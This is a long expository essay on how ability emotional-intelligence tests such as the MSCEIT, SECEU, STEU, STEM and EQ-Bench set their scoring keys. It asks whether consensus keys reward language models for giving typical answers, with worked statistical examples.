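# Consensus-scored tests of emotional and social reasoning, and whether they reward language models for typical answers

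## Tests of emotional and social reasoning, and the problem of the right answer

Emotional intelligence is skill at perceiving emotions, understanding their causes and effects, and managing them in oneself and others. Psychologists measure it in two ways. Some give people a questionnaire about themselves (do you usually notice when a friend is upset?) and treat the result as a kind of personality trait. Others set problems and score the answers, and they call what they measure *ability emotional intelligence*. Mortillaro and Schlegel (2023), in *Embracing the Emotion in Emotional Intelligence Measurement*, link the questionnaires to typical performance, which is how a person tends to behave, and the problem-solving tests to maximal performance, which is the best that person can do when trying. According to Robinson (2024), in *Ability-Related Emotional Intelligence*, researchers now mostly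 prefer the problem-solving tests, partly because the scores can't be equated with personality traits. Researchers still disagree about how well the tests measure the ability.

Many of these tests are *situational judgment tests*, in which the test-taker reads a short description of a situation and picks the best or most likely response from a few options. Employers use the format too. The Government of Canada publishes sample items in which job candidates mark the most and least effective actions. The options in one item include explaining a client's perspective to the team and telling the client that she is to blame.

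MacCann and Roberts published a pair of tests in 2008 in *New Paradigms for Assessing Emotional Intelligence*. One of them, the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU), has 42 items, most of them a sentence or two long. One item begins: "A supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's work." The test-taker then chooses what Alfonso most likely feels from joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. The keyed answer is relief. Joy also seems plausible, but a companion item helps explain why it earns no credit. That item, in MacCann and Roberts's own list, *Items from the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU)*, gives the same pattern without names: "An unwanted situation becomes less likely or stops altogether." According to the theory behind the test, this pattern produces relief, while joy comes from getting something one wanted.

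The companion test, the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), has 44 items about what to do in a given situation. In one, Surbhi has just started a job where he knows nobody and nobody is especially friendly. He could enjoy himself with his friends after work, concentrate on doing the job well, make an effort to talk to people, or leave for somewhere nicer. The instructions tell test-takers to choose the most effective action, which may not be the nicest or the one they would take themselves. The keyed answer is to make an effort to talk to people, because 83.3% of the experts chose it (ten people, if the panel had twelve). The rest chose concentrating on the work.

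The right answer was less clear for other items in the STEM. In one, a junior employee accuses a man called Teo of causing an equipment fault. Half the experts said Teo should ignore the accusation, and half said he should explain that the fault wasn't his. But when experts rated each option separately, the highest average rating went to learning more about the equipment, which none of them had picked as the best answer. Two reasonable ways of consulting experts therefore led to different right answers for the same item.

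Anyone can check the answer to an arithmetic item such as 17 times 24 without a survey or a panel. Adding up seventeen twenty-fours gives 408, and the answer would still be 408 if everyone on Earth said 398. Nobody can check an answer about Alfonso in an equivalent way, and nobody can ask him because he doesn't exist.

Psychologists have long disagreed about how much this matters. In 2001 Richard Roberts, Moshe Zeidner and Gerald Matthews suggested that tests of this kind may have no objective answers, and that a test scored by group agreement perhaps measures conformity. The test-makers Mayer, Salovey and colleagues replied in *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence* that ordinary intelligence tests also depend partly on judgment. Repeating a string of digits has a plain right answer, but a team of developers has to decide how good each response to a vocabulary or comprehension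 question is. They also argued that emotional information is about how people relate to one another, so what most people would feel in a situation is part of what gives an emotion its general meaning.

The argument from meaning seems right for part of what these items measure. Whether to call a feeling "relief" or "joy" is largely a question about English, which usage does settle. The argument seems weaker for the rest, which involves predicting what a particular person will feel or what will improve Surbhi's working life, because a majority can predict wrongly.

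### Where the key comes from

A *scoring key* is the rule that sets how many points each possible answer earns. Nobody can check the answers directly, so test-makers have drawn their keys from five sources.

A *consensus key* comes from the answers of a large sample of ordinary people, and test-takers score well by agreeing with the sample. An *expert key* comes from people chosen by the test-maker for their knowledge of emotion, such as researchers or therapists. A *theory key* comes from a psychological theory, such as one that links types of situation to emotions, and the answer that fits the theory is correct no matter how many people would choose another. A *target key* comes from the person whom the item describes. In the Emotional Accuracy Test, for example, test-takers watch videos in which a young woman talks about an emotional event in her life. They rate how strongly she felt each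 of ten emotions and are scored on how close they come to her own ratings. A *veridical key* comes from experts who consult the research, discuss their differences and drop the items on which they can't agree. Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, adopted this method after using both consensus and expert keys on earlier tests. They note that target keys suit only some questions, and that the person described may react unusually.

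The seven tests below recur in research on people or on language models. The MSCEIT (Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test) is the most widely used ability test, and the MSCEIT 2 is its 2025 revision. Wang, Li and colleagues built the SECEU (Situational Evaluation of Complex Emotional Understanding) for both people and models in *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023). The GEMOK-Blends (Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test) covers mixed emotions, and the GECo (Geneva Emotional Competence Test) covers emotions at work.

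| Test | What the test-taker does | Source of the key |
|---|---|---|
| MSCEIT | Judges emotions in faces and pictures, and the effects of actions in stories | Consensus or expert |
| MSCEIT 2 | Solves similar problems, mostly by choosing or ranking options | Veridical |
| SECEU | Divides ten points among four emotions that a character might feel | Consensus |
| STEM | Chooses the most effective of four actions | Expert |
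| STEU | Chooses the likeliest of five emotions, or the likeliest cause of one | Theory |
| GEMOK-Blends | Chooses the pair of emotions that best fits a longer story | Theory |
| GECo (regulation and management parts) | Chooses thoughts or actions in a workplace scene | Theory |

"Consensus-scored" is therefore a fair description of the SECEU, and of the MSCEIT when the scorer uses the general sample, but not of the other five. Specialists get this wrong as well. Haag, Bellinghausen and Jilinskaya-Pandey (2021), in *QEPro*, list the STEU among tests with consensus and expert scoring and give the STEM as an example of scoring by theory. The person who built both tests describes them differently. MacCann (2006), in *New Approaches to Measuring Emotional Intelligence*, took the STEU's key from Ira Roseman's appraisal theory, on which emotions arise from how people evaluate events, and assembled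 two expert panels for the STEM, one of twelve people and one of six. (Haag and colleagues have a partial excuse: the thesis also contains an alternative STEM key, based on research into coping.)

A high score means something different under each key. On the SECEU, it means that a person's ratings were close to the average ratings of 541 Chinese students, while on the STEU it means that their answers matched those derived from Roseman's appraisal theory. An objection to one key therefore needn't apply to the other. The two keys are less independent than their labels suggest, though, because appraisal theories are based partly on what people report feeling in various situations, so the theoretically correct answer will often be the popular one too.

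### Three routes to the same answer

A language model is, in practice, a very large neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of mostly human writing, adjusting the network at each position to make the word the writer actually used a little more probable. This training minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. It favours true continuations over false ones only to the extent that people tend to write true things. Developers then train the model to answer questions, using examples of good answers and ratings of its own replies, among other things.

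Language models do well on these tests. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models the STEM, the STEU, the GEMOK-Blends and the two GECo parts. The models averaged 81% correct, against 56% in the human samples from the original studies. The researchers conclude that the models' responses are consistent with accurate knowledge of emotions, but add that it remains unclear how a model arrives at its answers. There are also reasons to doubt what a good score shows. Two of OpenAI's older and weaker models scored at or above the human average on the SECEU. *EQ-Bench* (2023), which introduced a competing test, treats this result as a weakness of the SECEU.

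A model could reach the keyed answer to the Alfonso question, "relief", in at least three ways.

The model may be recalling the item. MacCann and Roberts's items are on a public page of the American Psychological Association, along with the correct STEU answers and the expert weights for the STEM. The page has a notice reserving all rights over AI training, but that doesn't show whether the text ended up in a training set. I would be surprised if recall explained everything.

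The models averaged 86% on the regulation part of the GECo, whose copyrighted items Schlegel and colleagues could not reprint. The models did no better on the three tests whose full item lists are openly posted, averaging 78% on the STEM, 78% on the STEU and 85% on the GEMOK-Blends. If they had relied mostly on recall of test items, they would probably have scored higher on the posted tests, though the comparison is rough because the formats differ and copyright doesn't keep every copy off the web.

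The model may instead be predicting what people usually say. In stories, letters and office gossip, people are usually relieved when an unpleasant boss leaves. A model trained on enough of this writing can predict that Alfonso will feel relieved from just the words "unpleasant", "supervisor" and "leaves".

The model may instead be working out the answer from the details of the case. According to Mortillaro and Schlegel, a person with a good understanding of emotion infers how the other person sees the event. Here that means inferring whether Alfonso expected it, whether it helps or hinders what he wants, whether he holds somebody responsible, and whether he feels able to cope. Suppose the supervisor had also promised Alfonso a promotion, that nobody else will honour the promise, and that he had put up with two miserable years to get it. Sadness now looks like a better answer than relief.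 A respondent who works from the details will switch to sadness, while one who supplies the usual ending to stories about bad bosses will still choose relief.

The score doesn't show which of these routes a respondent took, because it only counts matches with the key. If the keyed answer were also the one most people would give on 30 of the STEU's 42 items, a respondent who always gave the popular answer would score 30, and so would one who thought through every item but made mistakes on 12. Only a score above 30 would show that some of the respondent's correct answers were not the popular ones. Finding that threshold requires the human answers to every item as well as the key.

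Which items a model gets right is limited evidence of how it chooses its answers. Across 105 items, Schlegel and colleagues found a correlation of .46 between the share of people and the share of models answering correctly, and they suggest that both may use the cues in the text in a similar way. This is possible, but a model that simply gave the popular answer would produce a similar pattern, because the popular answer is the one scored as correct on any item that most people get right.

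Predicting the typical answer and working out the case also overlap, which makes it harder to ask which one a test rewards. The STEU question asks what Alfonso is *most likely* to feel, so knowing what people usually feel is part of the skill being tested. Mayer, Salovey and their co-authors counted the memory of earlier instances of feelings among the things that support emotional reasoning, and people presumably answer many items from such memories. Under a consensus key, predicting the typical answer earns the points. But people's answers depend on the details of a case, so a program that predicts those answers well for situations nobody has written about has to be sensitive to the details too. At some level of accuracy, it becomes unclear what working out the case would add.

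The useful question, then, is how much of a model's success would remain on cases like the altered Alfonso item, where a detail in the description makes the usual answer wrong. This is narrower than asking whether the model "really" understands emotions.

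## How consensus keys work and what they reward

Under a consensus key, a test-taker who notices a detail that makes the usual answer wrong gets credit only if much of the sample noticed it too. The psychologists who developed these keys knew that a majority can be mistaken, but they had serious reasons for using the method.

### Why test-makers ask the crowd

Legree, Psotka and colleagues (2005), in *Using Consensus Based Measurement to Assess Emotional Intelligence*, imagine someone testing the vocabulary of American colonists before Noah Webster compiled his dictionary. A survey of ordinary colonists would have been a more reasonable source for the key than professors at Oxford and Cambridge, who might have seemed the natural experts but might have rejected American words such as "skunk" and "hickory". The researchers argue that knowledge about emotions and social life is in a similar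 state. People pick it up through experience, nobody has set it down in an authoritative form, and it isn't clear who the experts are.

The statistical part of the argument rests on the assumption that each person's rating of an action is the right value plus an error of their own, and that these errors are independent and average out to zero. Averaging the ratings of *n* people then shrinks the typical error by a factor of √*n*, so the average of 400 beginners is typically off by a twentieth as much as a single beginner's rating. An error that everyone shares doesn't shrink, however many people the test-maker asks.

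Legree and colleagues first compared the two kinds of key on a test for supervisors, with 49 interpersonal problems and 198 possible actions. They expected the test-takers' average ratings to correlate with those of a few experts at between .40 and .60. The correlation was .72, and they estimated it would be .95 if both sets of averages were free of random error. Three datasets with more experts showed closer agreement. In the table, the fourth column compares the keys themselves, and the fifth compares people's scores under each key.

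| Test | Ordinary respondents | Experts | Correlation of keys | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor judgment | 193 | A small panel | .72 | .88 |
| Judgment of non-commissioned officers | 1,891 | 88 | .89 | .95 |
| MSCEIT | 2,112 | 21 emotion researchers | .91 | .98 |
| Military leadership | 355 cadets | 50 lieutenant colonels | .96 | Above .995 |

The last row is the most surprising, because the lieutenant colonels had served for 18 years on average and the cadets had barely begun. Even the average ratings of the weakest quarter of cadets correlated .85 with the officers'. However, these cadets' averages were bunched near the middle of the scale. Two actions that differed by one point in the officers' ratings differed by only about 0.3 points in theirs.

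These figures show that a crowd can replace an expert panel, but they are weaker evidence that either group is right. A correlation over hundreds of actions depends mostly on the contrast between plainly good and plainly bad ones, so it can be high even when the crowd and the panel disagree about which of the two best actions is better. Experts who shared the crowd's mistaken ideas would also agree with it just as closely.

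*An Investigation of Empirical Scoring Methods for Ability Measurement* (Jobmann, 2018) tested consensus keys on problems with known answers. Some of the data came from 15,992 students who answered 18 mathematics items in the 2011 round of TIMSS, an international study of school achievement. Consensus recovered the correct key perfectly in the full sample but performed badly among students of low ability. In simulated data, consensus also worked when able people answered easy items, but with weak respondents or hard items it could give the most credit to the worst answer. Samples of 1,000 students did no better than samples of 200, as one would expect if the problem is errors that people share.

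The case for a consensus key depends on the people sampled being good at the items, which is easy to check for mathematics but not for emotions. Most adults can probably tell relief from joy in a simple story, but it is less safe to assume that most will notice a detail that makes the usual answer wrong.

Evidence from outside a test can give its consensus key some support. Legree and colleagues asked soldiers how much a driver should slow down in various conditions, such as snow or a family quarrel, and scored them by how close their answers were to the average. Soldiers who came closer had been in slightly fewer crashes, with correlations between −.11 and −.20. The average answer therefore seems to reflect some knowledge of safe driving, even though the key used no expert judgments.

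### Credit for the popular answer

Most of the tests discussed here use one of three scoring rules. In the table, *p*ⱼ is the share of the sample that chose option *j*, *x*ₖ is a test-taker's rating of emotion *k*, and *m*ₖ is the sample's average rating of that emotion.

| Rule | Score on one item | Answer with the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Mode scoring | 1 if *j* is the most common answer, otherwise 0 | The modal answer |
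| Proportion scoring | *p*ⱼ | The modal answer |
| Distance scoring | √[(*x*₁ − *m*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *m*₂)² + …], where lower is better | The sample's average ratings |

In *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests*, Barchard and Russell (2006) use the example of a photographed face that 60% of a sample call sad, 20% scared, 15% angry and 5% happy. Under mode scoring, answering "sad" earns 1 point and answering "scared" earns 0. Under proportion scoring, the same answers earn 0.60 and 0.20.

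The modal answer is the best one under both of these rules. Suppose a respondent gives option *j* with probability *q*ⱼ, and that this option earns *s*ⱼ points. The respondent's expected score is *q*₁*s*₁ + *q*₂*s*₂ + …, a weighted average of the points on offer. A weighted average can't exceed its largest value, so nobody can do better than to always give the option with the most points, which is the modal answer. The *modal respondent*, an imaginary test-taker who gives the modal answer on every item, therefore gets the highest possible score.

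A respondent who always picks the most common answer can score well above the average person. If the sample splits 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent on an item, proportion scoring gives that respondent 0.50. A person drawn at random from the sample has a 50% chance of earning 0.50, a 30% chance of earning 0.30, and so on, for an average of 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365.

Over 40 such items, the modal respondent earns 20 points and the average person 14.6. How unusual that 5.4-point gap is depends on how much people's totals vary. If people differ only by chance, so that every answer is a fresh draw from the same four shares, the standard deviation is 0.149 for one item and 0.149 × √40 = 0.94 for the total. The modal respondent is then 5.4 / 0.94 = 5.7 standard deviations above the average, a score that about one person in a trillion would match.

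Real gaps are smaller, mainly because people don't differ only by chance. Some consistently give popular answers, whether from skill, good reading or a conventional outlook, while others often don't, and this spreads out the totals. An average correlation of just .10 between items raises the standard deviation of the total to 2.09 and reduces the gap to 2.6 standard deviations. Easy items also narrow the gap, because ordinary people give the modal answer most of the time. When the sample splits 80, 10, 5 and 5 percent, the gap over 40 items is 3.2 standard deviations even if people differ only by chance. But a respondent 2.6 standard deviations above the average still outscores about 99% of people if the totals follow a normal curve.

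Now suppose the answer chosen by 15% is right, because the description contains a detail that everyone else missed. Respondents who caught the detail earn 0.15 points, and those who gave the modal answer earn 0.50. Someone who caught such details on 10 of the 40 items and gave the modal answer to the rest would score 16.5 points. That is comfortably above the human average, but 3.5 points below the score of someone who gave the modal answer to every item.

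### Credit for steadiness

Distance scoring suits tests on which people rate several emotions instead of choosing one. The sample's average ratings are the key, so a respondent who reproduces them has a distance of zero, which is a perfect score. The perfect answer may be one that no one in the sample gave. For example, if half the sample rates an emotion 8 and the other half rates it 2, the perfect rating is 5.

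This rule also gives credit for steadiness. Imagine that someone could answer the same item afresh many times, and call the average of all those answers the person's usual rating. Then:

expected squared distance from the key = (distance of the usual rating from the key)² + average squared distance of single answers from the usual rating

Statisticians call the distance of the usual rating from the key *bias*, and the scatter of single answers around the usual rating *noise*. Two people who both have a bias of 2 points can score differently because of noise. If one gives the same ratings every time, her distance is always 2. If the other's ratings vary by about 2 points with mood and attention, his typical distance is √(4 + 4), or roughly 2.8. On the SECEU, an average distance of 2.0 is better than about four fifths of people achieve, while 2.8 is close to the human average.

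### The SECEU

Wang and colleagues built the SECEU on this rule. Each of its 40 items describes a scene at school, in a family or in social life, with a twist that should produce mixed feelings. In one, a man thinks he did badly in a mathematics competition and then learns he finished in the top ten. Test-takers divide ten points among surprised, joyful, puzzled and proud. The researchers told the 541 students that there were no right or wrong answers, and used their average ratings as the key.

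A respondent's score is the average distance from the key over the 40 items. The students' mean was 2.79, with a standard deviation of 0.82 and a range from 1.40 to 6.29. The researchers then converted the scores to an "EQ" that works like an IQ:

EQ = 100 + 15 × (2.79 − score) / 0.82

The models the researchers tested in 2023 are now outdated, but the results show how the formula behaves. GPT-4, the strongest of them, scored 1.89, for an EQ of 117, higher than 89% of the students. Babbage, a small model from 2020, scored 2.78, for an EQ of 100, though it gave no usable answers until the researchers added worked examples to its prompt. DaVinci, a model from the same family and nearly sixty times larger, had an EQ of only 87 with the same kind of help.

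The models may have done well partly because their ratings were less noisy than the students'. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each word. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.1 for most of their tests and to 0 for the rest, which removes most of the noise from a model's ratings.

A respondent can also score well by answering cautiously. Wang and colleagues publish the key for two items. In one, a model aeroplane crashes a minute after take-off and its builder finds a part she could improve. The students' averages were 3.56 points for expectant, 3.09 for excited, 1.78 for joyful and 1.57 for frustrated. In the other, Aunt Li has a malignant tumour with a slim chance of a cure, and the averages were 3.45 for desperate, 2.33 for sad, 2.17 for helpless and 2.04 for fear. The distances below are calculated from these averages and do not come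 from the paper.

| Answer | Distance, aeroplane item | Distance, tumour item |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points for every emotion | 1.69 | 1.12 |
| 5, 3, 1 and 1 points, in the key's own order | 1.74 | 2.30 |
| No answer, entered as four zeros | 5.28 | 5.12 |
| All ten points for the students' top emotion | 7.53 | 7.56 |

Someone could rate all four emotions equally without reading the story. On both items, this answer scores better than GPT-4's average for the whole test and better than a 5, 3, 1, 1 answer that puts the emotions in the right order. The bottom rows show that on these items even a missing answer, which Wang and colleagues entered as four zeros, comes closer to the key than a bold answer that correctly identifies the strongest emotion.

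Two items out of forty are too few to establish how an equal rater would do on the full test. The squared distance for equal ratings is the sum of the four squared key values minus 25, so this strategy would do much worse on any item where the students' points went mostly to one emotion. Flat keys may be common, though, because the test offers four plausible emotions for each scene, and averaging over hundreds of people who favour different ones pulls the values together. A weak model that spread its points fairly evenly could then score like an average person. We can't tell from Babbage's score whether it did this.

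Wang and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the test works. The first is its high internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of .94 out of a maximum of 1. Students who were close to the key on some items tended to be close on others. But a habitual way of answering would also produce consistent scores, because a student who habitually puts most of the points on one emotion will be far from the key on nearly every item.

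The researchers also gave the test to three experts: a human resources professional, a specialist in psychological testing and an associate professor of psychology. Each did better than at least 73% of the students, and their average did better than 99%. The researchers probably averaged the experts' ratings before scoring them, in which case the 99% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The students' differences from the key average zero by construction, so averaging the ratings of any three randomly chosen students cuts the expected squared distance from the key to about a third. That would reduce a typical distance of 2.79 to roughly 1.7, which means the average of three ordinary students would probably outscore GPT-4.

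Wang and colleagues tried to check whether models that got human scores did so in a human way. They listed each student's distances on the 40 items and correlated this list with the average list of the other students. A high correlation meant that the student did well and badly on the same items as the others. They did the same for the models. The students' correlations averaged .20, with a standard deviation of .17. GPT-4's was .28 and Babbage's was −.12. Koala, a chatbot with an EQ of only 83, had the highest at .43. The researchers took any correlation more than one standard deviation below the students' average as a sign that a model used a qualitatively different mechanism. Babbage and three other models were in this group.

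The idea is good, but 40 items are too few for it. A correlation of about .20 computed from 40 items has a standard error of about .15, so chance could produce nearly all the spread among the students. The 95% confidence interval for Babbage runs from about −.42 to .20 and just reaches the human average. The measure also varied with the prompt. GPT-3.5-turbo's correlation ranged from −.05 to .29, enough to move the same network from the "different mechanism" group to well above the average student.

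### A key set by the test's author

In *EQ-Bench*, Samuel Paech blames the SECEU's odd rankings partly on its key. He suggests that using the average person's ratings as the right answer may have compressed the top of the scale to near the human average. He also objects to the rule that the ratings must add up to ten, because a language model writes its numbers in order, so the early ratings limit the later ones, and small models are bad at arithmetic. He adds that when the four emotions are similar and plausible, it is unclear which should be rated stronger.

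Paech's replacement has 60 questions about short dialogues that GPT-4 wrote to show conflict or tension. In one, an artist named Cecilia tells a critic named Brandon that he dissects art like a corpse. The model being tested rates from 0 to 10 how offended, empathetic, confident and dismissive Brandon feels, then criticises its own answer and may revise it. Paech chose the reference ratings for all the questions himself. Brandon's are 1 for offended, 0 for empathetic, 4 for confident and 5 for dismissive.

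The scoring still measures distance from the reference, but slightly differently. A program rescales the model's four ratings to add up to 10, sums their absolute differences from the reference, and subtracts that sum from 10. If a model rates Brandon 6, 0, 7 and 7, the ratings become 3, 0, 3.5 and 3.5. They differ from the reference by 2, 0, 0.5 and 1.5, so the model scores 6. Paech chose to subtract from 10 so that random answers would average about zero, and he reports the final scores out of 100.

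The SECEU and EQ-Bench rank models very differently. Oasst, an open chatbot, scored higher than Koala on the SECEU (an EQ of 107 versus 83) but lower on EQ-Bench (7.69 versus 24.92). OpenAI's Curie was above the human average on the SECEU but close to random on EQ-Bench. EQ-Bench scores correlated .97 with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, and .94 with a ranking based on which of two chatbots' replies people preferred.

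EQ-Bench was clearly better at separating strong models from weak ones. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the key, because Paech also changed the stories, the emotions and the rating format. The choice of emotions may have mattered more. Equal ratings for Brandon would earn 2 points out of 10, because the list includes one emotion he plainly doesn't feel and another he barely feels. A crowd would probably rate those two low as well, so its key for this item might not be flat.

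Paech takes the .97 correlation with an academic exam as a sign that emotional understanding draws on general intelligence in language models, but the correlation would look the same if the questions measured general ability and little else. Paech acknowledges that the questions have no objectively correct answers and that the test can't measure more understanding than its author has. A model that read Brandon better than Paech did would lose points, much as a perceptive student would on the SECEU. Paech also had no human sample, so an EQ-Bench score can't show how a model compares with people.

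### What consensus keys cost human test-takers

A test with a consensus key has trouble including hard items. On a four-option item with mode scoring, at least a quarter of the sample must be scored as right, or more than half if one option wins a majority. If a perceptive few would get an item right and everyone else would get it wrong, the item is given the wrong key, so it looks easy and the perceptive few lose a point.

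Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, looked for this weakness in the answers of 729 French-speaking Belgians. They used item response theory, a set of statistical models that estimate how the chance of giving each answer to an item changes with a person's ability. The MSCEIT's items were too easy to challenge people with high scores, and the test best distinguished between people with low scores. For most items, the people most likely to choose the best-scoring answer were not the ones with the highest estimated ability. On 43 of the 50 items about perceiving emotions in faces and pictures, the most common rating was 1, meaning the emotion was absent, so people could earn many of their points for perceiving emotions by reporting that there were none.

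Fiori and colleagues scored the answers with the MSCEIT's expert key, so their evidence on consensus keys is indirect. Their findings probably apply to consensus scoring too, because scores under the two keys correlated between .94 and .99 on the parts of the test. Their method is also circular, because they estimated each person's ability from the same answers and key that they were examining. Their analysis is good evidence that the items were easy for these people, but it can't show which answers were right.

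Barchard and Russell prove that when two groups differ in their most common answer, mode scoring usually favours the larger group. Suppose a sample has 70 women and 30 men, and that 60% of the women choose option A while 60% of the men choose option B. Everyone else chooses the other option. A is the most common answer, chosen by 54% of the sample, so the women average 0.60 points and the men 0.40. With 30 women and 70 men, B would be the most common answer and the averages would swap, even though the same percentage of each group chose each option. Barchard and Russell point out that this is absurd if the smaller group consists of experts.

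Proportion scoring greatly reduces this bias. In the same example, A earns 0.54 and B earns 0.46, so the women average 0.508 and the men 0.492. Barchard and Russell show that a group can even score higher under another group's key than under its own, so they recommend proportion scoring. It fails when the members of each group agree with one another but not with the other group, which Barchard and Russell think is unlikely on ability tests but possible when values affect the answers. Using a separate key for each group would remove the bias, but it would assume that all groups are equally able and may be illegal in hiring. None of these remedies helps people from groups the test-maker never sampled. For the SECEU, this includes anyone who isn't a young Chinese student and, in a sense, the models, which took it in English.

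The remaining problem is that people use rating scales differently. Huyghe, Hovasapian and Fontaine (2022), in *The Scoring Challenge of Emotional Intelligence Ability Tests*, draw on earlier work that separates three features of a person's ratings: which items the person rates higher than others, how high the ratings are overall, and how widely they spread. Consensus scores on rating scales combine all three, though only the first should reflect emotional ability. The other two partly reflect habits, such as a tendency to agree with items regardless of their content.

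Suppose the key for four reactions is 4, 2, 4 and 2 on a five-point scale. Someone who rates them 5, 3, 5 and 3 has separated the likely reactions from the unlikely ones perfectly, but is one point too high throughout. Someone else rates every reaction 3. Both are one point off on every reaction, so distance scoring treats them as equally good.

Huyghe and colleagues looked for such habits in 1,184 young people in Belgium, Britain, Germany and Spain, who rated four possible reactions to each of six scenes. Half the reactions were likely and half unlikely. A statistical model in which emotional ability alone explained the ratings fitted badly in every country. The fit improved when the researchers added a general tendency to give high ratings, and again when they allowed for people's particular reactions to each scene. In the British data, an index of fit on which 1 is perfect and .95 is good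 rose from .74 to .83 and then to .96. Fontaine, Sekwena and colleagues (*Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests*, 2022) found a similar separation between ability and rating habits in data from 2,303 people who took the MSCEIT or a set of other tests that included the STEU and STEM.

*EQ-Bench* cites Huyghe and colleagues for the claim that crowd-based keys introduce bias. Their paper supports that claim for bias from rating habits, but it is not evidence that such keys compress scores at the top of the scale. The SECEU is partly protected from rating habits because the points must add up to ten, so nobody can rate all four emotions high. People can still differ in how unevenly they spread the points, and the aeroplane and tumour items show how much an uneven spread can lower a score.

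Test-makers can remove the effect of both habits by correlating a person's ratings with the key instead of measuring the distance between them. The person who answered 5, 3, 5 and 3 then gets a correlation of 1, and the person who gave every reaction a 3 gets no credit, because ratings that never vary can't correlate with anything. The sample's own average ratings get a perfect score under either method, with a correlation of 1 or a distance of zero.

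## Expert, theory and veridical keys, and how models score on them

Unlike these corrections, a key based on expert judgment or theory can change whose judgment counts as right, since it may give no credit to the answer most people choose. How often this happens matters for language models, because a model that merely predicts the popular answer loses points only where that answer differs from the key.

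### From the crowd to the experts

John Mayer, Peter Salovey and David Caruso, who developed the MSCEIT, at first preferred to score answers by consensus. They argued that emotional expressions and the language of emotion had evolved, so people in general should know what they mean. Their 1999 test, the MEIS (Multi-Factor Emotional Intelligence Scale), also had an expert key, but the only experts were two of its developers. Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews scored people's answers with both keys and extracted a general factor, which reflects what the different tasks have in common, from each set of scores. The two factors correlated at only .26. In their 2001 reply, Mayer and colleagues pointed out that overall scores had correlated at .48, and that the keys disagreed most on perceiving emotions, where the correlation was .02.

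The developers of the MSCEIT asked 21 members of the International Society for Research on Emotion to take the test independently, then applied proportion scoring to their answers. Scores under the expert and consensus keys correlated at .98. Agreement on separate parts of the test is a little lower. *The Role of Intelligence Quotient and Emotional Intelligence in Cognitive Control Processes* (Checa and Fernández-Berrocal, 2015) gives a range of .76 to .91 for the four branches. *Trait and Ability Emotional Intelligence and Its Impact on Sports Performance* (Kopp, Reichert and Jekauc, 2021) gives .89 to .99 for the German version.

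The test's developers took the high correlation as a sign that the crowd had been right. They argued that people become experts on emotion partly by studying how everyone else feels and behaves, so the crowd sees the same things as the experts, only less clearly. Experts can tell a genuine smile from a tense, false one, and a large crowd probably can too. In physics, by contrast, many children think that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, and averaging their opinions won't correct the mistake.

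The same reply contains an example that supports the opposite conclusion. Mayer and colleagues expected that most people, if asked why Billy beat up Bobby, would say that Billy was unhappy with himself, as early theories of bullying held. More recent research had suggested that bullies tend to have high self-esteem. An expert who knew only the older theory would make the same mistake as the crowd and still raise the correlation between expert and crowd answers.

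The correlation of .98 would be about as high if the 21 researchers had no expertise, so it can't settle the matter. Suppose 21 people drawn at random answer an item on which the population splits 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent. The share choosing the top option will typically differ from 50 percent by √(0.5 × 0.5 / 21), or 11 percentage points, but that option will still come first about four times in five. Over the MSCEIT's 141 items, most of these errors cancel. If scores on different items correlate at about .09, roughly what the test's reliability implies, then people's total scores under the random panel's key and the population's key will correlate at about .98.

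Some evidence suggests that the researchers did know more than a random panel. In *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT V2.0* (2003), the test's developers reported that the experts agreed with one another more than the general sample did, particularly where research gives clearer answers, as it does for emotions in faces. That could reflect better judgment or just familiarity with the same research. Either way, it is less reassuring for questions that have been studied little, such as how best to handle an angry friend.

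### The veridical key of the MSCEIT 2

The developers still defended the old scoring in *The validity of the MSCEIT* (2012), a reply to Andrew Maul's criticism. By 2025 they had replaced it with veridical scoring, which is closer to how the makers of established intelligence tests decide which answers are correct.

Mayer and colleagues recruited eight psychologists with doctorates and published research in the area. Four worked in Europe, two in North America, one in Asia and one in Australia. The panel received a manual of 12 to 22 pages on the research relevant to each of the test's four domains. With the manuals available, the experts scored every option on 159 items, giving 2 for full credit, 0 for none or, on some items, 1 for partial credit. They then discussed the options they had scored differently, and four of them met in Toronto to finish the work. After a pilot study with 523 people,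 the research team sent eight doubtful items back to the panel, which removed six, leaving 153.

When twenty-one people answer alone, the key only combines what they already believe. A panel with a manual and time to discuss the items can revise its first impressions, so it could follow the research on bullies even if that marks most people wrong. This is an advantage over both older keys. Its practical importance depends on how many items have an unpopular keyed answer, which the number of discarded items doesn't show.

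Popular answers can also re-enter the test in two ways. Like appraisal theory, the manuals draw partly on what people report feeling, so they will often favour the typical answer. One type of question in the MSCEIT 2 asks how energetic and how pleasant an emotion is, and it is hard to see what could settle this except many people's ratings. The developers also planned to select items that correlated positively with a general factor underlying the whole test, as 137 of the 153 did in a first analysis. An item can fail this check even when the panel's answer is right, if people who do well on the rest of the test tend to do worse on it.

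### Keys for the tests that models have taken

The STEM's expert panels had at most twelve members, who had no manual or discussion to correct their first impressions. The other tests that Schlegel and colleagues gave to language models rely on theories.

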